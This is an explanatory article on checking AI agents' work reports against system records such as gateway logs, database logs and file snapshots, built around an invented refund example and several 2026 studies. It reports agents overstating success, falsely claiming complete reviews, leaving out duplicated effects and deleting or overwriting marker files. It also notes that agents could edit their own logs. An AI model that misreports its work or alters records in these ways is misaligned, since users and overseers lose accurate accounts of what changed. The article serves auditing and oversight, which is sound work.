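# Recording what an AI agent changed: system records compared with the agent's own report

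## Who writes the record of an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to edit files, run commands, update a database, send messages or move money, as well as answer in text. At the end of a task, the agent usually writes its user a short report of what it did. The user can learn what changed from this report or from records that the affected systems made, such as saved copies of files, a database's log or a payment provider's ledger.

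Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of what changed. More than a third of the 435 reports the researchers annotated contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

### From a request to a changed system

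A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or use a service. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a closing message to the user, which can come after hundreds of calls.

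In Bolin's example, the request is a short entry containing the name of a tool (`shell`), its arguments (the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the directory to run it in) and an identifier. Another entry with the same identifier holds the output. The model only describes the command, the harness starts it, and the operating system reads the file. Zhu and Cai (2026) summarise the division of labour in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." They write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the task.

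An effect is a change that the agent's work causes in the world outside the model, such as an edited file, an updated database row, a sent message or a transfer of money. Tool calls and effects do not correspond one to one. A call that prints a file changes nothing, and a call can also fail without changing anything. A single call that starts a script can alter a thousand files.

The closing message also doesn't establish whether an effect occurred. Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code on the user's machine, yet every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the message from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists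 in the database. The same guide sketches a test for a support agent handling a refund, which checks the agent's tool calls and, separately, whether the refund's status is now "processed".

### The refund example

The example below follows a refund, because a single refund involves several systems. The shop and the agent are invented.

A customer has received a damaged item in order 4182, which came to $120 in total. The user asks an agent to refund $48 for the item, mark the order refunded, email the customer and fix the script `labels.py`. The agent reports all four as done and adds that all tests pass. Seven effects occurred:

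| Effect | System that changed |
|---|---|
| A refund of $48 | Payment provider |
| Another refund of $48 | Payment provider |
| A change to the row of order 4182 | Shop database |
| A change to a row of loyalty points | Shop database |
| One email to the customer | Email service |
| An edit to `labels.py` | File system |
| A change to a package manager's settings file in the home directory | File system |

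A database trigger wrote the loyalty-points row. A trigger is code inside the database that runs automatically when certain data change, so the agent did not need to request this change. No tests ran.

The user who reads only the report sees its five statements but not the table. Reconciling the two means matching the agent's claims with the recorded effects, then explaining and resolving any mismatches. How completely anyone can do this depends on which records exist and who or what wrote them.

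### The model, the relay and the changed system

The model writes the report and any preceding reasoning that the provider makes available. It bases both on the text in its context, which includes the outputs of earlier tool calls. If no output mentioned the loyalty points, even an honest report could not include an observation of that row. The reasoning is often unavailable. In the Codex entries that Bolin prints, it consists of a short summary and a block of encrypted content that only the provider's server can decrypt.

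The software that relays the calls writes a different kind of record. The harness keeps a trajectory, a log of the run that contains tool calls, the outputs returned and, where available, reasoning. Some organisations also send the calls through a separate program, a gateway, which keeps its own log of calls and responses. The contents of such a log come from several sources. The harness makes the entry, but the model writes the arguments, and whatever program ran writes the output. If the model writes a script whose last line prints "all tests pass", the harness will log that message correctly even if it is false.

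*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitoring agents from the outside, treats the trajectory as the agent's record of itself and accepts it as evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative. This seems slightly too strong for the calls themselves, because a harness is ordinary code that copies each call, and a model that misdescribes a command in its report does not change the command in the log. The objection is stronger for what happens inside a call. In one of the study's runs, the agent executed a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The trajectory recorded this as a single action, while the monitor, which logged system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection), recorded 35 connections.

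A system record comes from the system that changed, or from the operating system beneath it, not from the agent. The shop's database logs its row changes, and the payment provider enters each refund in a ledger. Many online services keep an audit log, a list of who did what to which object and when. People kept such records long before agents existed, mostly to recover from crashes or to bill correctly. The records usually have no field for the agent or its task. They identify "who" by a database account, an access key or a process number, which a person or another program may share. Establishing that a particular agent caused a recorded change during a particular task is a separate step, called attribution.

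### What to ask of any record

Whether an agent could have written or altered a record depends as much on where the record is stored as on which program produced it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file under the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's documentation of that directory adds that the operating system's file permissions are the only protection. Agents typically run with their user's privileges, as Bühler and colleagues note, so unless a sandbox prevents it, an agent can issue a command that edits the log of its own commands. This doesn't imply that agents do so, but the file alone cannot rule it out. System records can also be affected, since an agent with administrator rights on a database may be able to switch off the database's logging.

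One remedy is to move the record out of the agent's reach and sign it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that every call needing a credential must pass through. The component writes one record per call, signs it with its own key and chains the records together cryptographically, so that any later change to them can be detected. File edits need no credential, so they bypass the component. The harness may still report them, but the design labels those entries "runtime-reported" because the agent's own harness produced them. Such labels take almost no work to add and would improve many logs that have no signatures.

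Signatures protect a record only from the moment it is written. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" for a designated set of actions, such as tool calls and file writes. For each action, the record must bind the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that neither the agent nor its operator can later deny or change any of them undetected. The record can still preserve a misleading output as securely as a true one, and it may omit actions outside the designated set.

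Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from inside it. Auditors may question the company's staff, but the answers alone are never sufficient for a relevant assertion. The standard also covers electronic documents that the company received from outside and then gave to the auditor. The auditor must find out how the company obtained and processed such a document, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. Agents routinely create the same situation, for example when an agent pastes a payment provider's response into its report, because the response began as a system record but reached the user through the model.

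Coverage is the probability that a given record captures an effect of a given kind when it occurs. Calling a log "complete" therefore means little without saying which kinds of effect it covers. For example, a database's transaction log can hold every committed row change, including those made by triggers, but it will contain nothing about an email sent through another service.

**Can a reader tell from the record what the change meant?** *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and keeping enough fields to reconstruct it. In its example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query's arguments and the data that came back. The call counts as covered, but nobody can recover what it did. Better logging fixes that, but even a perfect record of the edit to `labels.py` gives only the old and new lines. Whether the new lines fix the script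 depends on what the user wanted from it. The semantic gap is the difference between what a raw record contains (bytes, rows, calls) and what happened in terms of the task. It tends to widen the further from the model the record is made. The record that is hardest for an agent to forge, such as a list of system calls, is often the hardest for a customer-service manager to read.

### States and events

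System records come in two basic forms, comparisons of states and logs of events. For a comparison, somebody saves a snapshot, or copy of the state, before the agent starts and another after it finishes, then computes the difference. A log has an entry for each change, in the order the changes occurred. Change data capture produces a log by reading a database's committed changes as a stream, usually from the database's transaction log.

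Comparing snapshots can miss changes that an event log records, such as a file that the agent creates and then deletes. Suppose a system takes snapshots of a folder at 10:00 and 10:03, and the agent creates `tmp.csv` at 10:01 and deletes it at 10:02. The snapshots are identical, so comparing them shows no changes, while an event log of the folder lists both the creation and the deletion. If another program read the file before the agent deleted it and sent its contents elsewhere, the empty comparison would be badly misleading.

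Agents sometimes delete or overwrite evidence of what happened during their work. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, placed a small program in the agent's working folder that wrote a marker file whenever it ran, while a monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file creation, change, deletion and renaming. The program ran in 62 of 90 trials. The agent had deleted the marker by the end of 6 of those trials and overwritten it in 4 more, so the folder's final state did not show what the monitor had logged. In one other trial, a file at the marker's path wrongly suggested that the program had run, because the agent had saved its own report there. All trials used one minimal harness, so the proportions may not carry over to other setups, but any agent that can write to the folder could change the marker in these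 ways.

Event logs also have gaps, and a state comparison can sometimes fill them. The Linux manual's *inotify(7)* lists many limitations of inotify, a facility that notifies programs of file events. The facility does not report changes a program makes through memory-mapping, which treats a file's contents as part of the program's own memory. It also misses changes that another machine makes on a network file system, and watching a folder does not cover its subfolders. If events arrive faster than the monitoring program reads them, the queue overflows and the excess events are lost. Identical events in a row may merge into one, so the log is unreliable for counting. The entries also do not identify the user or process that made a change. Comparing two snapshots would catch a memory-mapped edit if the edit was still there when the second snapshot was taken.

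The easiest check is a read-back, a fresh query of the changed system's current state. It has no earlier state to compare with, and what it can catch depends on what is queried. In the refund example, a check like the one sketched in Anthropic's guide would probably miss a second refund, because the status would be "processed" after either one refund or two.

When a run has both snapshots and an event log, each can be used to check the other. The final state can be computed from the starting snapshot and a complete event log, but the events can't be worked out from two snapshots, because many different sequences of changes lead from one to the other. One can therefore replay the log from the starting snapshot and compare the result with the final snapshot. If they differ, the log is missing at least one change or records one incorrectly. A match is weaker evidence, because a log that omits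 both the creation and the deletion of a file still produces the correct final state.

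## How often agents' reports disagree with the records

The largest studies of agents' reports compare them with the trajectory rather than with records from the systems that changed. Developers have published thousands of session transcripts, but researchers have no access to the machines on which those sessions ran. Yang and colleagues note that they could not restore the original environments from the transcripts. In the refund example, a comparison with the trajectory would expose the false statement that all tests pass, but it would reveal the change to the loyalty points only if a tool's output showed it.

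A report can omit something the agent did, claim something that did not happen, or describe a real action but overstate its result. In the refund example, the agent omitted the second refund and made a false claim about the tests. It did edit `labels.py`, so its claim that it fixed the script is an overstatement only if the script still fails.

### False claims in ordinary coding sessions

To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They took one report per session where they could, and kept 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the annotations. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it identifiably went further than the records supported. A claim that a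 function worked did not count as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. They did not count claims they could not resolve as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the researchers' own internal traffic. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, about a twentieth of the 37.24% from the other analysis of that collection. A language model judged each session, and a second model argued against every verdict of "severe". That verdict required either flagrant conduct, such as inventing test results, or serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false assurance. A miscounted to-do list would therefore count toward the 37.24% but not the 1.8%. The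 two figures are compatible if many reports contain an error but few contain a grave one. The second standard was stricter in one respect, because the judge had to treat "it works" as overselling if the agent had never tried the thing it described.

A third figure from SWE-chat is too unreliable to support the first. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a language model to check claims against the trajectory, and it judged 35.3% of them unsupported. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. The researchers report the 35.3% but draw no conclusion from it. The human coder's much higher rejection rate can't serve as an estimate for all claims either, because the sample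 came from the claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. They used a language model to extract episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.

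This percentage is a share of complaints, not of agents' reports. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or fewer than one for every five sessions. The method also misses false claims that the developer never noticed, or noticed and fixed without comment. If the user in the refund example believed that the tests had passed, the session would add nothing to the count.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. They did not necessarily become more frequent, because the total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. The growing share may also partly reflect an increase in command-line sessions in the later months, since self-reporting problems were more common among episodes in command-line tools (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). When the researchers analysed the two settings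 separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

### Real work with an overstated result

Yang and colleagues examined 1,221 of the self-reporting annotations made by Tang and colleagues to learn what form the errors take. They kept only the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 339 claims they could classify. A claim could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

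| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent wrote that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the old one |

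Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result, but the pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) that the user wanted updated drew on a different branch. The code-hosting service's record was enough to expose the error, because it showed that the pull request had not been updated. A deployment log naming the running version would expose the false statement about the new release, and a directory listing would give the correct number of to-do files.

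Records of changes are much less useful for detecting other overstatements. In 71 of the 339 claims, the agent promised behaviour under some condition that its code did not handle. One agent had to make a database migration create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent wrote "All tasks complete", but the code stopped before creating the indexes if a table had a certain kind of key. Even a perfect record of the edit would not be enough to identify this mistake. Somebody had to read the code, or run it on such a table and check for the indexes. In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and wrote that it should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

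The 69.3% probably overstates this category's share of all false claims. Users discover a broken fix when they try to use it, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of why the fix was necessary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours errors that users noticed and agents conceded.

Claims about actions that never took place are simpler to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that wrote "All tests pass" when its commands had only searched the test files. Another agent wrote that it had created a pull request, but its trajectory contained only commands that inspected a run of automated checks and read the configuration files for such runs. The hosting service's audit log could settle the second claim, since creating a pull request changes something on the service. A test run may change nothing, so comparing file snapshots might not show whether the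 tests ran. Checking the test claim requires a record of which programs started, either in the trajectory or from the operating system.

After a user challenged a claim, correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. A few long cases raise these averages, and the medians are three turns and 5.57 minutes. Yang and colleagues excluded the time between the agent's output and the user's next message, so the figures leave out most of the time people spent reading and checking. They also don't measure the consequences of false claims that went undetected.

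### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. They sorted the steps of the agent's stated plan, its tool calls and the claims in its report into six types of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network, orchestrating (managing task lists or other agents) and other. They then matched each claim to at most one tool call. For a log L and a report R, omission is

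Om(L, R) = 1 − (tool calls in L that a claim in R matches) / (all tool calls in L).

The mean was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one tool call in eleven. In a related test, a language model received only the report and had to reconstruct how many actions of each type the agent had taken. It scored 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The omission figure mostly reflects how short reports are. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one call, a session with those numbers could cover at most 4 of 59 calls, or 7%, even if the agent was candid. "I edited twelve files" would count as one match. Many of the missing calls only read or searched files, which few users would want listed. The study therefore doesn't show how many effects agents leave out. Measuring that would require system records, because even a reported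 tool call can have effects that appear in neither the report nor the trajectory.

The researchers also tested whether agents describe their plan instead of what they did. They measured how far the work departed from the plan P as

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of action types that appears in both lists in the same order, and |P| is the number of planned steps. They then subtracted the report's match with the log from its match with the plan:

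Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more closely than it resembles the work. The median was exactly zero, but the value tended to rise as the work departed further from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). This held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three lists. Some of the correlation may come from the method itself, because a log that lacks one type of action will tend to match both the plan and the report less well. The measure covers only the types and order of actions, so a report that closely matches the plan by this measure can still be right about the outcome.

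### Reports on unfinished reviews

An experiment can establish what an agent should have done more firmly than a transcript can. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times. All the files fitted within the models' context limits. In the prompt, they also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

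A program then searched the tool outputs for lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one such line. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. For those runs, a language model read the agent's delivered work and decided whether it disclosed the gap, did not mention it or explicitly claimed a complete review. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro has only 40 runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

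| Model | All files touched | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | False claim of a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
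| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Across all models, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention that the review was incomplete in another 27.5%. The models' ranking depends heavily on whether these omissions are counted. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims, but it left the gap unmentioned in more than half of its runs. Opus 5 never left the gap unmentioned, so all of its misleading reports were explicit false claims.

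The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that the review might have missed some.

In a further 1,200 runs, six of the models either had to delegate parts of the work to subagents or could not use them. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. As a share of all runs, however, misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5%. This figure matters too, because a user who receives a report doesn't know in advance whether the review was complete.

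These rates should not be applied to ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the comparison. The errors also concern reading, which does not change files or data, so no file snapshot or database log would reveal that an agent had skipped half of the proofs. A log of system calls could show which files a program opened, but not which lines reached the model.

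### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the trajectory and returns a verdict with supporting evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

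On 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline. About one in eleven of the claims it flagged as unfaithful was faithful. Its macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of claims assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's claims that are found).

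These scores measure agreement with people who had read the same trajectories. Neither the annotators nor the detector looked at the systems that had changed, so both would miss any error that doesn't appear in the trajectory. In one case, an agent wrote that the command `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The trajectory showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, while FaithDetector flagged it. A snapshot of the folder would have shown whether the file existed. In the refund example, the detector could flag the claim about the tests, but it could not check the payment provider's ledger.

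### What developers publish about their own models

AI companies describe a model's tests and risks in system cards, some of which now cover false claims of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in an automated audit before release, the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complied with instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

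Users need absolute rates, not just relative improvements, to know how often to expect a false claim, and those rates depend on the test. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a second-hand figure of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

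## Tool-call logs kept by a gateway between agent and systems

The trajectories in most of those studies came from the agents' own harnesses. An organisation that wants a more independent record can use a gateway, which can both log and refuse calls.

Many gateways handle the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness acts as a client and connects to servers, programs that each list a set of tools and run them on request. In the refund example, the shop might have one server for payments, one for its database and one for email.

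### From the model's request to the log entry

Suppose the model produces a call to a tool named `create_refund`, with order 4182 and $48 as the arguments. The harness turns the call into an MCP request and sends it to the gateway. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published a sample request with the current version in July, in which two headers contain the method (`tools/call`) and the tool's name. The body repeats both and adds an identifier, the arguments and a `_meta` field for information about the request, which in the sample is the client's name and version.

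The gateway first identifies the caller. It should rely on a credential, such as an access token issued to this agent for this user, rather than the client's name, which the client chooses itself. The gateway then checks the call against the organisation's policy. It can apply a rule about which agents may make refunds by reading only the headers, but to enforce a limit of $50 per refund, it must also read the arguments in the body.

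If the policy allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment server, which contacts the payment provider. The answer comes back by the same route, and the gateway copies it into the log before passing it to the harness. In a careful design, the gateway also logs the request before forwarding it, because a crash while it waits for the answer could otherwise leave a refund with no entry.

The entries for the two refunds might look like this:

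| Field | Call that timed out | Retry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call id | 17 | 18 | Harness |
| Tool | `create_refund` | `create_refund` | Model |
| Arguments | Order 4182, $48 | Order 4182, $48 | Model |
| Time sent | 10:14:05 | 10:14:41 | Gateway |
| Response | None within 30 seconds | Success | Payment server |
| Agent and user | The shop's agent, for the user who set the task | The same | Credential |
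| Policy decision | Allowed | Allowed | Gateway |

The gateway itself produces only the time and the policy decision, and copies or derives the rest.

### Inside the harness, at a proxy or through OpenTelemetry

A log inside the harness covers the most calls, including shell commands and file edits that never reach a gateway. Besides keeping a trajectory, some harnesses offer hooks, scripts that run before or after each tool call. A hook can immediately send a copy of the call to another machine, so the agent cannot edit that copy later. But someone who can change the harness's settings may be able to switch the hook off.

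Harness logs can also contain text that no model wrote. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that none of the agents had produced. For 21 of the 25, the public collection containing these runs lists an agent other than the one whose request the filter rejected as the cause of the failure. Labelling each log entry with the component that produced it would make such mistakes less likely.

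A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proxy is a gateway that receives MCP requests and forwards them to the servers. It can run on a machine the agent can't reach, but it receives only calls that use the protocol. Earlier versions of the protocol had sessions, and a session id could show that several calls came over the same connection. The July version removed sessions, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. A gateway therefore needs some other id to connect the calls belonging to a task.

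The same version deprecates an MCP feature called Logging, although it will keep working for at least twelve months. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, the feature carried log messages from the server to the client. It did not provide an independent record of tool calls. The foundation suggests using the server's error output or OpenTelemetry instead.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and the harness, the gateway and the server can all use it. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Spans that share an id form a trace, which can record a request across several programs. OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions for generative AI spans and their fields, so that different monitoring products can read them.

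One of these conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. Such a span can show that the model requested a refund, but not that the harness acted on the request. The conventions for MCP are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, a list of field names such as `mcp.method.name`, now directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI, and OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, describes the MCP conventions as still experimental. Logs kept for years should therefore include the version of the conventions they follow.

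Operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough to measure response times, but not to count the refunds an agent made.

### A request and an answer are not an effect

A complete gateway entry is good evidence that the gateway forwarded a request and received an answer. But the refund is a change in the payment provider's ledger, which contains neither the request nor the answer.

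Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five outcomes of a request to change something. The service may never execute it, execute it before answering, execute it late, execute part of it or execute it more than once. Two outcomes s and s′ are "observation-equivalent" for a response o if

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. A timeout is compatible with a request that never executed, one that executed but whose answer got lost, and one that is still in progress. The log entry is identical in all three cases, so reading it more carefully won't help.

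Even when a tool responds, the status it returns can be misleading. OpenObserve points out that a failed tool can return `isError: true` in a response that is successful at the protocol level. A gateway that logs only the protocol status would then record the failure as a success. Wang and colleagues found tools that reported success after receiving a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` as an argument. In that case the log is more useful than the response alone because it also contains the arguments, including the placeholder.

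### A timeout followed by a retry

In the refund example, the log contains a call with no answer and a second call that succeeded. The provider's ledger contains two refunds of $48, although someone reading only the log would naturally assume that the first call had failed. The two refunds totaled less than the $120 the customer had paid, so the provider had no reason to reject the second because of its amount.

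The protocol does not link the retry to the original call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new id. Closing the stream does not reliably stop the original request either. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for these connections, the server must treat the closure as a cancellation, but it should stop work only "as soon as practical", and the refund may already have gone through by then.

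Li measured how often agents duplicate effects in this way, using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and causing faults such as timeouts at chosen points. Duplicates were counted from a ledger of every effect, not from the agent's account. When a service had executed the request but its response was lost, six frontier models repeated the effect in 0.5% of runs, because they usually queried the service before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, they produced a duplicate in 56% of runs, because the query found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and both requests eventually executed.

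Li also proves that checking before a retry cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose the original request never executed. An agent that always completes the task must send it again within some time T. Now suppose instead that the original is only slow and will execute after a delay δ, and that a change takes time λ to appear in queries. If δ > T + λ, the agent sees the same things before the retry as in the first case, so it sends the request again. The service then executes both requests.

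Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, the agent completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs when a program made it wait 120 seconds. With delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, it did so in only 84% of runs when it waited up to an hour. A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service execute a request only once, even if the request arrives repeatedly.

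Agents' reports rarely disclosed these duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A gateway log could help, because a program could flag every unanswered request followed by a similar one. The program should not require the two requests to be identical because, as Wang and colleagues note, the model generates a new request for each retry, so the wording or arguments may differ.

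This check depends on the retry appearing in the log. Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, and if the library sits between the gateway and the service, the log may show several attempts as one call. When Li added such retries without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The network can also deliver a request twice without any error. Frontier models produced duplicates in 74% of runs with this fault. A gateway on the agent's side of the fault would record one request and one success.

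Li's percentages apply to deliberately difficult conditions in simulated services, not to everyday use. They may be too low in one respect, because agents were instructed to perform every action exactly once. When six models were compared without that instruction, the share of runs with duplicates from requests still in progress rose from 58% to 71%.

### A success response for a queued job

A service can accept a job before doing it. For example, an email service may queue a message and immediately return "success", although the message could still fail to send. The log entry correctly records that response, but an agent that reports "I emailed the customer" is claiming more than the evidence supports.

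MCP has an optional extension called Tasks for work that takes time. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the server can answer a tool call with a handle, an identifier the client later uses to check on the job or cancel it. A useful log links the original call to these later checks. If the agent finishes before the job does, the last log entry may contain only the handle, and someone else must use it to find out what happened. The current version has no request for listing all outstanding tasks, so anyone who loses the handle may lose the easiest way to check on the job.

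MCP can also produce two similar calls for one effect. Under the current rules, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail answers `input_required`, and the client repeats its original call with the information attached. A program that counts refund calls would then count two, even if the provider made only one refund. To avoid this, the program would have to read the type of each result. A result marked `complete` is an ordinary answer, which could still be a message that a job has been queued.

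### A plausible wrong value

A tool can also return a normal-looking answer with the wrong content. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice. The study took 24 tasks from an existing benchmark with simulated services, including a file system, a trading interface and travel booking. A program between the agent and these services introduced at most one fault into each run:

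- a timeout
- a missing tool
- a rejected call, as if one of its parameters had a new name
- a wrong value in the same format as the correct one, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families completed 1,920 runs, including some without a fault as a comparison. In some of the other runs the fault never occurred, for example because the agent did not call the affected tool. Excluding those left 1,694 runs for analysis. Another language model read the call, the result and the agent's next message, and labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether a fault had occurred. Its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 runs that both labelled (kappa 0.69).

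Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did this in 26.8% of runs where the call succeeded without a fault, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points. In a separate test on two Claude models, telling them to check every result made no measurable difference.

The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind today's frontier, so newer models may do better. The method also counts a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but did not mention it. The gap between the two kinds of fault is more informative than either percentage, because both percentages come from the same models and tasks.

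Kraishan's program changed only the returned value and left the service's own data correct. A log on the agent's side of the program would therefore contain the wrong value, and an honest report from the agent would match it, while a log on the service's side would contain the correct value. An investigator with both logs could work out where the value changed. If the service itself returns a wrong value, both logs will contain it, and only a fresh query or the service's own data could expose the error.

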